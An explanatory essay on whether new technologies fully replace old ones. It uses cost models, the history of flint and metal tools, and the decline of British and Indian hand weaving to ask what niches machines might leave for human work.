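# Do new technologies ever fully replace old ones, and what does the record imply for human work?

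## What would it mean for one technology to dominate another?

Technological replacement happens when a newer way of doing a job pushes out an older one. The older technique may disappear from use entirely, or it may survive in a niche, where people still choose it for certain uses, in certain places or for certain buyers. Metal tools, power looms, steamships and motor vehicles displaced techniques that had been used for centuries or longer, yet stone blades, hand looms, sailing ships and working horses still exist somewhere.

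That last fact lends support to a hopeful argument about human work. If old techniques always keep a niche, then perhaps people will too, even beside machines that do every job better. The argument matters more as companies try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. But "survive" is a loose word. A handful of hobbyists can keep a craft going for ever without one of them making a living at it, and a worker who wonders what machines will leave for people to do is usually asking about the living. (The argument from comparative advantage, which turns on what each producer gives up to do a job, is a separate one and does not rest on the survival of old tools.)

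### Strict dominance and cost advantage

"Better" is also imprecise. One technique strictly dominates another if, in every use and every place, it produces the same result with less of at least one input and no more of any other. A cost advantage is weaker, because it means only that one technique is cheaper than another at the prices in a given place and time.

Suppose a weaver working by hand needs 50 hours and 1 unit of equipment to make 100 yards of cloth. (A unit of equipment is a fixed amount of wear on tools, priced at replacement cost.) A machine makes the same cloth with 10 hours of labour and 5 units of equipment. The machine uses 40 fewer hours but 4 more units, so neither method dominates. The machine is cheaper only when 4 units of equipment cost less than 40 hours' wages, or 10 hours' wages per unit.

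Now let an engineer bring out a later machine that needs 8 hours and 1 unit. It uses the same equipment as the hand method and 42 fewer hours. A change in the price of equipment can't help the hand loom, because both methods use the same amount of it, and any wage above zero counts against the method with more hours in it. The later machine strictly dominates the first machine as well. With wages at £1 an hour, 100 yards of cloth cost:

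| Price of one unit of equipment | By hand | First machine | Later machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £55 | £35 | £13 |
| £10 | £60 | £60 | £18 |
| £20 | £70 | £110 | £28 |

*Modelling a dynamic economy*, a section of CORE Econ's free online economics textbook, draws the same distinction with five ways of making 100 metres of cloth, each using a different mix of workers and coal. One method takes 3 workers and 7 tons of coal. Another takes 1 worker and 6 tons, so no firm that has to pay for its inputs would pick the first. A method with 5 workers and 5 tons is ruled out in the same way, because another needs only 4 workers and 2 tons. Both comparisons rest on engineering facts alone, but a firm needs to know prices to choose among the three remaining methods, which use 1 worker and 6 tons, 4 workers and 2 tons, and 10 workers and 1 ton. At £10 a worker and £20 a ton, they cost £130, £80 and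 £120. If coal falls to £5 a ton, they cost £40, £50 and £105, and the method that burns the most coal of the three becomes the cheapest. Only the ratio of the two prices affects the choice, since doubling both would double the cost of every method.

A technology can therefore have a cost advantage in one country but not in another. In the early 1700s a building labourer's wage was higher, relative to the price of energy, in Newcastle and London than in Paris, and much higher than in Beijing. CORE Econ's *Cheap coal, expensive labour* uses that gap to explain why machines that saved labour and burned coal became profitable first in England. Engineers then improved the machines. In the textbook's example, a method using 1 worker and 6 tons of coal gives way to one using 1 worker and 3 tons, which dominates it. The improved method also costs less than the labour-heavy one (4 workers, 2 tons)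 at most prices, but does not dominate it because it burns one more ton of coal. Where a worker costs less than a third as much as a ton of coal, the labour-heavy method is still cheaper. According to CORE Econ, some countries still use techniques that Britain replaced during the Industrial Revolution because their labour is very cheap. This niche for older techniques would shrink if wages rose.

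Strict dominance, as defined above, must be rare. A spinning wheel uses no coal, so a steam-powered mill that burns any coal needs more of one input and cannot strictly dominate it. Yet by the late nineteenth century, according to CORE Econ, a single spinning mule with a small crew could replace more than 1,000 spinners. The requirement that both technologies produce "the same result" is also hard to meet. A mill can't supply a buyer who wants cloth because a person wove it, however low the mill's costs fall.

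Escaping strict dominance does not guarantee the older technique a niche. Suppose a machine needs 1 hour and 2 units of equipment to do what a hand loom does with 50 hours and 1 unit. The machine does not strictly dominate, because it uses more equipment. But the hand loom is cheaper only where a unit of equipment costs more than 49 hours' wages, and if no such place exists, cost alone will eliminate it. Strict dominance is enough to stop people buying the older technique, but so is a large enough cost advantage, and whether an advantage is large enough depends on the prices and uses people face.

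The range of uses in which a new technology is better matters as much as the size of its advantage. If a weaving machine can make only plain cloth, hand weavers keep the patterned trade, which may even grow because cheap plain cloth leaves buyers with money to spend on something fancier. A machine that weaves any pattern takes that trade too. A technology that can replace an older one in nearly all its uses is a general substitute. One that can replace it in fewer uses can leave the older technology with plenty of work for a long time, as the railway did with the horse.

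### Why old machines stay in use beside new ones

Old techniques also persist for a reason unrelated to niches. In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the economist W. E. G. Salter asked why outdated machines keep running in the same industries as the latest ones. His answer, as Harcourt restates it in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*, was that the owner of an old machine need only expect to cover its running costs, while the buyer of a new one must expect to cover total costs, including a normal profit on the purchase. Harcourt writes in *Pay Policy, Accumulation and Productivity* (1997) that "bygones are bygones", since the money that went into the old machine is spent whether or not it runs.

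Owners keep an existing machine or animal while its running cost is below the full cost of the new alternative. Suppose an old machine costs £60 a year to run, and a new one with the same output costs £40 a year to run and £30 a year to pay off, or £70 in all. Replacing the old machine would mean spending £70 a year to save £60, so the owner keeps it. But someone buying a machine would choose the new model, because if the old model's purchase price came to £25 a year, another one would cost £85 a year in all. The owner gives up the old machine when it wears out, when repairs push its running cost past £70, or when a better model brings the full cost of replacement below £60. A high scrap value can hasten replacement, because an owner who keeps the machine forgoes the money from selling it.

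Across a whole industry, the rule closes plants in order of running cost, highest first. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, rank existing plants by their running cost per unit of output. The gap between the market price and a plant's running cost is its quasi-rent, which goes towards capital the owner has already sunk. A firm builds a new plant only if it expects the price to cover both running costs and yearly capital costs. The new plant's output lowers the price, and the plant with the highest running cost closes because the price no longer covers that cost. Førsund and Hjalmarsson add that a plant can have a positive quasi-rent and still leave its owner unable to service the debt on it. Ownership may then change hands while production continues, so a technique can stay in use after the owner who relied on it becomes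 insolvent.

By the same logic, old equipment can stay in use even when a new technique strictly dominates the old one, though there is no reason to buy more of it. The later weaving machine uses 8 hours of labor and 1 unit of equipment. A weaver who already owns a hand loom and doesn't plan to replace it can treat the wear on it as free. Her cloth then costs 50 hours' wages, while the machine's costs 8 hours' wages plus the unit of equipment. If that unit costs more than 42 hours' wages, she keeps using the hand loom.

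How long old equipment stays in use depends heavily on wages. Suppose wages make up £50 of the old machine's £60 running cost, but only £20 of the new machine's £70. If wages rise by half, the old machine costs £85 and the new one £80, so the old one is scrapped. Salter thought he could see this effect when comparing Britain with the United States. In a passage that Bardhan and Priale (1996) quote in *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model*, he reported that the best British plants were about as productive as the best American ones, but that Britain had a much longer "tail" of plants using outmoded methods. He connected the difference with higher real wages in the United States, which made old plant uneconomic sooner. He offered this as "some evidence" from the reports of productivity missions, and it falls well short of a test. The mechanism itself is hard to dispute, and Harcourt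 adds that a declining industry lasts longer if its pay follows its own low productivity, because its old machines remain profitable to run. Its workers may then bear the cost of its survival through lower wages.

So the presence of old and new technologies side by side during a transition doesn't prove that the old one has a niche. It helps to know what people are still buying. Harley (1973), in *On the Persistence of Old Techniques*, a study of North American wooden shipbuilding, objects to measuring replacement by the new technique's share of everything in service, because that share reflects separate decisions about what to buy and what to scrap. Diesel's share of locomotives in service could rise in a year when owners bought no diesels and many steam engines, provided they scrapped even more old steam engines. An observer watching only diesel's share would miss that buyers still preferred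 steam. According to Harley, this happened several times in shipbuilding.

New purchases are the better guide, but they can also mislead. British yards were routinely building iron ships by the mid-1850s, yet wooden shipbuilding remained an important industry in North America until the mid-1880s, when it practically disappeared. The replacement rule can't directly explain those thirty years of orders, since each buyer was paying full price for a new ship rather than keeping an old one. An observer in 1875 could reasonably have concluded from those orders that wooden ships had a lasting niche, but the industry had only about a decade left.

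### Three tests for survival

The loosest test of whether an old technique survives is whether anyone anywhere practices it. One person is enough, even an enthusiast who revived a dead craft from books, but we learn almost nothing about human work from a technique passing this test.

A second test is the residual share, meaning the part of a market, or of the old technique's peak numbers, that remains after replacement has run its course. These two measures can give very different results. For example, 100,000 hand weavers might supply the whole market for cloth at their peak. If machines then arrive, the market grows tenfold, and 10,000 hand weavers remain, each making as much as before, they are 10 per cent of the peak workforce but supply only 1 per cent of the cloth. A weaver's family would care more about the first number, and a historian of the cloth trade about the second. Timing also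 matters, because a count taken halfway through replacement includes old equipment that owners are running only until it wears out.

The third test is whether using the technique covers upkeep cost, which is the cost of keeping a worker or animal alive and working. For a person this is the subsistence wage. Upkeep makes the replacement rule work differently for living things than for machines. The cost of raising a horse or training a weaver is sunk, just like the purchase price of a loom, but feed and rent fall due every week. A weaver has to eat even when there are no orders, while a loom's owner can leave it in a shed for ten years at almost no cost and start it up again if trade improves.

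One case can pass the first test and fail the third, as the later weaving machine shows. With labour at £1 an hour and equipment at £5 a unit, its cloth costs £13 per 100 yards. A hand weaver who sells at that price spends £5 on equipment and has £8 left for 50 hours' work, or 16p an hour. If a week's food, fuel and rent come to £20, a machine worker who earns £50 in a 50-hour week can cover them, while the hand weaver falls £12 short. A hand weaver with a pension, a smallholding or a spouse in better-paid work might still carry on for years. The technique would then survive without supporting the weaver. The number of hand weavers might even stay high for a while, if thousands knew no other trade and lived on savings or charity.

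The result would change if some customers were willing to pay £30 for 100 yards of cloth because a person wove it. The weaver would have £25 left after paying for equipment and could live on the work. The number of weavers who could do this would depend on the number of such customers.

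## Did metal end the use of stone tools?

Metal took thousands of years to replace stone. In the southern Levant, the region around modern Israel and Jordan, people began making copper tools in the late fifth millennium BCE and were still making flint ones in the tenth century BCE. Manclossi, Rosen and Boëda (2019), in *From Stone to Metal*, divide the flint tools of this long overlap into five industries. Two of them, bladelets and flat scrapers, died out for reasons with no direct link to metal. The other three (axes, sickle blades and simple flakes) gave way to metal at very different dates:

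| Flint tool | Replacement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Axes, adzes and chisels | Copper axes | Early 4th millennium BCE |
| Flakes for butchering | Bronze knives | Mostly 2nd millennium BCE |
| Sickle blades | Iron sickles | 10th–9th centuries BCE |
| Flakes for other daily jobs | Iron blades | 10th–9th centuries BCE, after a long decline |

The classification behind these dates draws on Rosen's *Lithics after the Stone Age*, the first comprehensive typology of the region's later stone tools. *The Decline and Fall of Flint* describes metal's replacement of stone as a series of episodes, and warns that it looks like one steady process only because we know how important metal later became.

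### Why copper and bronze left most flint in use

Metal replaced flint axes before other stone tools, though it was not obviously better. Copper axes had already existed for centuries, but as valuables. Archaeologists have found only 46 from the Chalcolithic period (about 4500 to 3900 BCE), mostly in hoards, caches and burials, and apparently unused. Flint axes have been found at almost every site from the period, and many are broken. Pure copper is soft, and Manclossi and colleagues think people kept these early copper axes for ritual.

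Early in the fourth millennium, flint axes quickly disappeared and copper axes replaced them. Smiths still cast these from pure copper in the same way as before, but the supply of copper had changed. Settlements near the desert ores began producing copper for export, and part-time smiths elsewhere melted down imported ingots, scrap and broken tools. At Arad, an Early Bronze Age town, excavators found copper axes in virtually every house.

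But cheaper copper did not bring copper sickles. For the next two thousand years, much of the metal went into things that people could not make from stone. The longest flint blades from the region measure about 25 centimetres, and flint is brittle. To get a longer edge, a toolmaker had to set several flints in a row, with one side of each buried in the haft. A smith could make a dagger more than 50 centimetres long with two edges and a point. Metal spearheads, daggers and swords had no real flint equivalents, so they took no work away from flint knappers.

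Knappers also changed their methods. Early in the fourth millennium BCE, newcomers brought in a technique for pressing long, regular blades off a block of flint with a lever. Learning it took a long apprenticeship, and Manclossi and colleagues estimate that about a dozen knappers and their apprentices supplied the whole southern Levant. Farmers snapped the blades into segments and fitted them into their own sickles. From about 2000 BCE, artisans sold finished sickles instead, with flints trimmed to fit closely together. That trade lasted another thousand years, so specialists were still working flint some three thousand years after the first copper tools.

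Iron ended the use of flint sickles. Experiments have found iron sickles more efficient than flint ones, but farmers switched only once iron was easier to get and probably cheaper, not when it first reached the region. Manclossi and colleagues put more weight on how people got their tools. Farmers already bought sickles from artisans, so a smith could easily take the flint worker's place. No doubt that helped, but farmers had been buying ready-made sickles for almost a thousand years without switching to bronze ones, so the habit of buying can't explain when they switched to iron. The price of iron is a more likely explanation, although the evidence shows only that iron had probably become cheaper.

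Cost must have mattered even more for everyday flakes. Anyone could knock a flake off a lump of flint, use it briefly and throw it away, and the many botched blows on surviving pieces suggest that ordinary people did. Bronze was scarce and fairly expensive, and for most household jobs it had to compete with a tool that took a few minutes to make.

Butchers switched to metal sooner. *Butchering technology and metal adoption in the Bronze Age southern Levant* (2026), summarised by Archaeology News Report (2026), used electron microscopy to tell stone cuts from metal cuts on animal bones at Tell Aphek in Israel. The marks were mostly from stone tools in the Early Bronze Age. Metal took over suddenly at the start of the Middle Bronze Age, around 2000 BCE, and had almost completely replaced stone by the end of the Late Bronze Age. Cut marks are a better guide here than the tools themselves, because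 a worn-out metal knife could be melted down, while a flint flake stayed where someone dropped it. Counting buried tools therefore makes stone look more common than it was.

Flint flakes are also found at later sites in the region, but Manclossi and colleagues find no sign that people made them regularly. They attribute most of the flakes to disturbed earlier layers, recycling or improvisation.

### How much faster is a steel axe?

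Anthropologists could ask people who had used stone axes, or watch them at work. The most detailed figures come from Carneiro (1979), in *Forest Clearance among the Yanomamo, Observations and Implications*. In 1975 he asked men in a Yanomamo village in southern Venezuela to clear a sixth of an acre of rainforest with machetes and steel axes, and he timed the felling of 25 trees. From those times he worked out a formula for the minutes needed to fell a tree *d* inches thick:

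t = 0.04 × d^2.19

For stone axes he had a single tree to go on, felled in a separate experiment. It gave him the multiplier in a second formula:

t = 0.1683 × d^2.7

The exponent came from geometry. A stone axe has a thick, bulging head that jams in a narrow cut, so the cutter must widen the cut as he deepens it. If its height and depth grow in proportion, the wood he has to remove increases with the cube of the trunk's diameter. Carneiro lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.7 because he suspected that cuts in bigger trees were a little narrower for their depth. A thin steel blade can work in a much narrower cut, so its advantage grows with the tree. For wood about as hard as oak, his formulas give:

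| Trunk diameter | Hours with stone | Hours with steel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 to 1 |
| 12 inches | 1.8 | 0.11 | 16 to 1 |
| 24 inches | 11.7 | 0.52 | 23 to 1 |
| 48 inches | 75.8 | 2.37 | 32 to 1 |

According to the formulas, felling every tree in a typical 1.7-acre garden takes 1,229 hours with stone and 64 with steel, a ratio of 19 to 1. The steel figure looks too low, because Carneiro's own timings imply about 102 hours for a garden that size, which would cut the ratio to 12 to 1.

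Nobody is likely to have spent 1,229 hours felling trees for one garden. At five hours a day, that would take 246 days, and the gap between rainy seasons lasted about five months at most. A gardener with a stone axe didn't have to chop down every tree. He could strip a ring of bark from a big tree so that it lost its leaves and let in the light, or burn the trunk and hack away the charcoal. Only 20 of the garden's 632 larger trees would be at least two feet thick, but felling them accounts for 46 per cent of the hours. Allowing for such shortcuts, Carneiro concludes in his text that clearing took 7 or 8 times as long with stone, and in his abstract that it took 8 to 10 times as long.

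Estimates from New Guinea are lower. Carneiro cites Richard Salisbury, whose Siane informants recalled that clearing land was three to four times slower with stone tools, and William Townsend, whose experiment with 91 trees among the Heve gave a ratio of 4.4 to 1. Tree size probably explains much of the gap. Only six of Townsend's trees were more than 10 inches thick, and most were well under 6. Carneiro's formulas give 3.7 to 1 for a 2-inch tree and 5 to 1 for a 3-inch one, so his results and Townsend's are closer than their overall ratios.

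European experiments with replica Neolithic axes provide a rough check on Carneiro's formula for stone axes. According to the French Ministry of Culture's *Felling the trees*, a willow 20 centimetres thick took 30 minutes to an hour to fell, and an ash took an hour to an hour and a half. Carneiro's formula gives about 44 minutes for a 20-centimetre trunk, before any adjustment for hardness. Willow is softer than the tree he relied on, so the replicas were probably slower than he would have predicted, but the estimate is in the right range.

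Stone axes could clear light woodland quickly. The Bactra Review's *Nature's Keepers* quotes an account of three men who cleared 5,000 square feet of birch with them in four hours. At that rate, a 1.7-acre garden would take about 180 person-hours, a seventh of Carneiro's total for rainforest. The quotation doesn't give the size of the birches, but they were presumably slim.

### How quickly did people switch?

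Steel axes outperformed stone ones at every trunk size in these comparisons. But making a steel axe takes ore, fuel and a smith, and a stone axe needs none of them, so stone may have remained useful where steel was hard to get. Good stone could be hard to get too. A vast area of the Amazon has no good stone, according to *The Revolution of the Ax*, and people there had to mount expeditions to fetch it. Polishing an axe head then took several days, and fitting a handle took further work.

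Once steel arrived in quantity, it could replace stone axes within a generation. The Siane used only stone tools when outsiders first explored the New Guinea highlands in 1933. Steel replaced them over the next 20 years, according to Salisbury's *Economic change among the Siane tribes of New Guinea*. The Siane had skipped the long period in which metal was soft or scarce. But a mature metal technology did not guarantee a fast switch. Manclossi and colleagues note that people in the Americas adopted metal tools slowly and selectively after Europeans brought them in the sixteenth century, and that the change depended on the growth of markets and trade networks.

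People who made stone axes for others lost their everyday market when their customers switched to metal. *Axe Makers of the Wahgi* (Burton 1984) describes an industry in the New Guinea highlands that worked many outcrops of hard rock. Before 1933, people there used stone axes daily and traded them widely, often in ceremonial exchanges. By 1981, when Burton wanted to make one, he had to find elders who could teach him how to mine, shape and haft the stone. The Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford now has his copy, alongside an original from the 1930s.

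### Where stone stayed in use

Some people kept stone axes because they had no steel. Art-Pacific's *Axes and Clubs* describes how art dealers tried to buy stone axes along the remote Brazza River in Indonesian New Guinea in 1989. The owners refused money and tobacco and would accept only a steel axe in exchange. They used their axes every day and could not easily replace the stone. They were evidently willing to give up stone, and a regular supply of steel would probably have ended the use of stone axes there.

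Hardy and Sillitoe found that the Wola of highland Papua New Guinea had steel tools by 1983 but still used stone for many everyday tasks. They sharpened arrow points with it, shaped bamboo instruments and smoothed wooden axe handles. A shortage of metal can't explain this. Suitable stone was plentiful nearby and the tools took little effort to make, so for a small job a stone flake only had to be good enough.

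New Guinea thus repeated part of the Levantine sequence in decades instead of millennia. Stone axes went out of use early, while simple stone flakes stayed in use. A faster axe was worth getting because felling trees took so many hours. Sharpening an arrow takes so little time that even a much better blade would save only minutes.

Even so, the use of stone flakes has declined. In the 1960s, according to the Australian Museum's *Learning Process*, highlanders who had grown up with stone tools used them only occasionally, to shape wood, bone and other organic materials. The Stone Age Institute's *Ethnoarchaeology Research* reports that only a few groups still have a robust stone-working tradition, including men in Indonesian New Guinea.

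People in Papua New Guinea have kept some stone axes for ceremonies. Steel's speed doesn't matter when a ceremony calls for a stone axe, so this use depends on people's preferences. Art-Pacific describes all stone implements there as purely ceremonial, but the Wola evidence contradicts this for flakes.

Other uses relied on stone's physical properties. Farmers in several periods set flint teeth into the underside of threshing sledges, heavy boards that animals dragged over the harvest to break up the straw and loosen the grain. Manclossi and colleagues treat these flints as one of two exceptions to the disappearance of regular flint-working. Archaeologists still disagree about when the sledges first appeared in the Levant.

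The other exception is the gunflint, which people used from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century. When a soldier pulled the trigger of a flintlock, a spring drove a piece of flint against steel, and the sparks lit the powder. Gunflints probably descended from the flints that Greeks and Romans struck to light fires. The flintlock created new demand for an old material, and knappers at Brandon in Suffolk made gunflints as a trade. Their market depended on the flintlock, but armies abandoned it in the nineteenth century for percussion caps, which needed no flint.

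Stone also has a small niche in surgery. Obsidian, a volcanic glass, breaks to a finer edge than a steel scalpel's. A few surgeons have operated with it, but it is brittle.

These surviving uses differ in whether anyone could earn a living from them. Levantine sickle makers and gunflint knappers sold stone goods to a steady market, and both trades collapsed when their customers changed equipment. The Wola made flakes for themselves in the middle of other work, so flake making could outlast the axe trade without a market or anyone earning a living from it. Some modern knappers have found a different kind of customer. In *Testing times*, Dilley describes the outreach he does through AncientCraft, a heritage service he founded in 2009 to make prehistory accessible. His audiences come to learn about the past, not because they need stone tools.

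## What happened to hand weaving after the power loom?

Mechanized spinning created a boom for British hand weavers before machines took their trade too. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The new spinning mills produced more yarn than the existing weavers could use, and nobody could yet weave it well by machine, so employers needed more weavers. The number of hand-loom weavers in the cotton trade rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

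The best hand weavers did very well. Chapman (1904), in *Lancashire Cotton Industry*, quotes a witness who remembered muslin weavers of about 1793 delivering their work in top boots and ruffled shirts. But weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, were already struggling. An Oldham diarist wrote that same year that they could hardly earn the necessities of life. Coarse weaving took no special skill and was quick to learn, so people who failed at finer work turned to it and crowded the trade.

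### How the two looms differed

Weaving means passing a crosswise thread (the weft) through lengthwise threads (the warp). Hand weavers did this with their own arms and legs, usually at home. In 1787 Edmund Cartwright patented a loom that did this mechanically, and factory owners later powered such looms with steam engines.

The early power loom saved little labour. In the first decade of the nineteenth century it was hardly faster than a hand loom, partly because the operator had to keep stopping it to dress the warp (prepare the threads for weaving). Between 1803 and 1804 William Radcliffe and his partner patented a way of dressing the warp before it went on the loom. By the mid-1820s, after other improvements, a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, and one boy minding two of them could match as many as fifteen cottage weavers.

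A factory owner had to weigh that saving in labour against the cost of the machine, the engine, the fuel and the building. Unlike a hand loom, a shed full of power looms had to keep running to pay for itself. In 1819 John Kennedy, writing on the rise of the cotton trade, still thought it "problematical" whether the saving covered these expenses. The power loom had a cost advantage that grew as engineers improved it, but it never strictly dominated the hand loom in the sense used earlier.

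Hand weavers of plain cotton could not count on buyers preferring their work, because the power loom made a more even fabric than any weaver could. It struck the shuttle with the same force every time. Chapman reports that dishonest manufacturers stamped hand-made cloth "power-loom" to sell it.

Hand weavers kept the finer and fancier trades for longer. Early power looms kept running after a thread broke, which presumably ruined more cloth when the threads were delicate. Setting up a loom for a new pattern also took time, which was easier to justify for a long run of plain cloth than for a few yards of something fashionable. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, adds that hand looms were still used for fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion. In Bolton, whose goods were poorly suited to the power loom, 7,000 to 8,000 hand weavers were at work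 in 1834, compared with 733 people minding 1,466 power looms. Power looms were only then beginning to take over the finest muslins.

### How many weavers remained, and what they earned

The best figures for the whole cotton trade come from the statistician George Wood, whose series Acemoglu and Johnson reprint. The table's power loom counts come from parliamentary papers and Chapman.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | All cotton factory workers |
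|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 126,000 |
| 1829–31 | 240,000 | 55,500 | 187,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 | 208,000 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 116,800 | 220,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | no figure | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | no figure | 452,000 |

By 1870 there were about 440,000 power looms. The number of hand weavers had fallen to 1.25 per cent of its peak by 1862. They must have made an even smaller share of the cloth, since each power loom produced several times as much as a hand loom.

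The early counts are rough. In *The Handloom Weavers*, a study of the Lancashire cotton weavers, Bythell (1969) thought 200,000 to 250,000 was a fair figure for the peak, as Acemoglu and Johnson report. An alternative estimate has the number still rising in 1834, when Wood's series had already begun to fall. By either estimate, the workforce held up through the 1820s while the number of power looms roughly quadrupled. Britain was importing twice as much raw cotton by the early 1830s as in 1820, so power looms could take a large share of the growth and still leave hand weavers with work. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, W. E. Hickson, who investigated the trade for the government in 1840, was surprised by how many cotton hand looms were still running.

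Anyone who judged the trade by its numbers in 1830 would have thought it healthy. Pay had collapsed long before. A parliamentary committee of 1835 worked out how much food a week's earnings would buy if a weaver spent a quarter of the money on each of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Chapman prints the results (there were 12 pence, written d, in a shilling, written s):

| Years | Weekly pay | Food it would buy |
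|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 lb |
| 1804–11 | 20s | 238 lb |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 131 lb |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 108 lb |
| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 83 lb |
| 1832–34 | 5s 6d | 83 lb |

Pay fell by 79 per cent, but the amount of food it bought fell by only 70 per cent because food became cheaper after the Napoleonic Wars. Measuring the food by weight makes the diet look better than it was, since nearly three quarters of the 281 pounds is potatoes, by far the cheapest of the four foods. Chapman regards these weavers as one extreme of the trade, though much of it was in a similar position. Wood's average for all cotton hand weavers fell from 20s a week in 1806 to 8s 3d in 1820 and 6s 3d in 1830. Cotton factory workers averaged 10s 4d in 1820, so hand weavers had gone from earning about twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less.

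Household accounts from near Colne, in east Lancashire, show that a family of six could earn 52s a week at the loom in 1814. Loom repairs, rent and similar costs took 5s 3d, which left 46s 9d for food, clothing and everything else. By 1833 the same family could earn 12s and had 7s 9d left after these costs, or less than 16d a head. Earnings had fallen by 77 per cent, but what remained after fixed costs had fallen by 83 per cent. Between 1825 and 1826 alone, the family's earnings dropped from 19s to under 12s. East Lancashire's hand-loom weavers rose in revolt in April 1826. Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* estimates that they numbered some 60,000 at the time, 40 per cent of the area's population.

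In 1894 an 81-year-old reader wrote to The Spectator about growing up in such a household, one of eight children who depended on hand looms. The Spectator's *The Handloom-Weavers of Lancashire* records that the family ate porridge for breakfast and supper, and potatoes and oatcakes for most dinners. They had meat only on Sundays, mainly bones boiled for soup.

Not every hand weaver was poor. In 1839, government commissioners sorted the trade by the strength and skill each kind of work needed. They found that weavers whose work took both, or took unusual skill, earned 20s to 28s a week. Those whose work needed neither suffered most, and the worst paid made 5s or 6s a week, sometimes for very long hours. Hand weaving could still provide a living, but for far fewer people than were still at their looms.

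### How the machine set the weaver's pay

In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen 2018), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that weavers' high earnings in the 1790s made a weaving machine more valuable, because each hour of labour it saved was worth more. Inventors could therefore bring a fairly poor machine into commercial use before perfecting it. They then improved it, and the improvements destroyed the weavers' high earnings.

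Suppose, for illustration, that a hand weaver takes two days to make a piece of cloth that a factory can make for 5s in all. If hand weavers earn 3s a day, the piece costs 6s by hand and the factory is cheaper. But if their pay drops to 2s a day, the piece costs 4s by hand, and a manufacturer has no reason to buy power looms. Low pay therefore protects the old technique for a while. If engineers then cut the factory's cost to 3s, hand weavers, who still need two days, can match it only by accepting 1s 6d a day. If the cost falls to 2s, they must accept 1s a day.

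Leaving yarn aside, let *p* be the factory's cost of weaving a piece, *e* the hand weaver's own expenses on it, and *h* the days it takes by hand. The most a weaver can earn per day while matching the factory is

w = (p − e) / h

Weavers could do little to raise their output, since a hand loom can go only as fast as a person can move, so every fall in the price of cloth reduced their earnings. *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (Allen 2016) describes this happening through the 1830s and 1840s, as better power looms kept lowering the price of cloth while hand weavers' output stayed much the same. After 1830 a fully employed weaver in Lancashire earned roughly what it cost to keep a family at bare subsistence. Building labourers there earned about a quarter more than hand weavers in 1770 and three times as much by 1840.

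Some evidence suggests that low pay slowed the spread of the power loom. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that hand weavers making cheap grades of cloth worked for so little that machinery saved employers almost nothing. The hand loom lasted in part of the coarse trade because of these low wages rather than the weavers' skill.

The power loom does not fully explain when hand weavers' pay fell. Average pay dropped by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, and in 1820 there was still only one power loom for every 17 hand weavers. Chapman thinks competition from the machine was not serious before 1812 at the earliest, and in many places not until much later. Much of the early fall must have had another cause, most likely the ease of entering the trade, which gained another 56,000 workers in those years even as pay dropped. Chapman also describes small masters with hardly any capital, who sold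 their cloth every week at whatever price they could get. The power loom better explains why pay kept falling after 1820 and never recovered.

### Why did so many people stay?

Many weavers could not support themselves on 5s 6d a week, but they kept weaving, partly because they had other sources of support. Parish relief and charitable funds kept whole districts from famine. Some weavers also had small farms, though Chapman notes that these families had to pay the local tax that supported other weavers. Many stole yarn from their employers and sold it. One employer opposed harsh measures against the theft because he feared many weavers could not live without it.

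Hand weavers had few factory jobs to move to in the 1810s, so pride can't explain why they stayed in their trade then. People at the time often blamed pride, and weavers did dislike factory discipline and fixed hours. Chapman agrees that they looked down on work in a shed. But cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, against 240,000 at hand looms. Bythell found that movement out of the trade was slow until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s. The first power-loom weavers were also nearly all women, helped by children, so a man of forty with a family had little chance of following his trade into the mill.

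Poverty made it harder for hand weavers to change work. Whole villages switched to weaving linen, but some weavers could not spare the few days it took to learn new work or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom.

### How Indian hand weaving survived

British factories sold their cheap cloth in India too, and in 1853 Marx accused the British of breaking up the Indian hand loom. Historians have argued ever since about whether he was right. *'Deindustrialization' Revisited* (2008), a study of weavers in the Central Provinces between about 1800 and 1947, sets out the dispute over whether the industry collapsed under imports or the weavers found a way to carry on.

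A great many hand weavers carried on, although hand spinning died out almost everywhere by the middle of the nineteenth century. The size of the machines' advantage helps explain the difference. By 1795, spinning machinery had cut the labour needed for a pound of yarn by a factor of more than 150, and no wage was low enough to make up for that. Thirty years later, the power loom's advantage in labour was about 15 to 1 at most, and its owner had to pay for far more equipment than a hand weaver did. Allen finds that in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, hand weavers in India and the Middle East could still compete with both local factories and British imports because wages were so low. Few people in India had better-paid work to go to, whereas in Britain the real earnings of building labourers were rising.

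Tirthankar Roy, an economic historian of India, puts more weight on what the weavers did. In *Traditional Industry in the Economy of Colonial India* (1999), he argues that many adapted. They bought cheap machine-spun yarn and took up better equipment such as the fly-shuttle, which lets a weaver throw the shuttle by pulling a cord. They also concentrated on cloth that mills made badly, such as saris with elaborate borders. Imports did the most damage in plain cloth. The two explanations are compatible, since low wages kept some weavers in work and specialised products kept others, but they imply very different earnings for weavers.

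India still has millions of hand-loom workers. The Fourth All India Handloom Census, taken in 2019–20, counted 2,673,891 weavers and 848,621 allied workers, who prepare yarn or finish cloth. In August 2026 the government was still using the census total of 3.52 million and said over 72 per cent of these workers were women (Press Information Bureau, 2026). No newer count exists because the government takes this census only every 8 to 12 years (Ministry of Textiles, 2024). In the 2010s the ministry said hand looms made about 15 per cent of the country's cloth.

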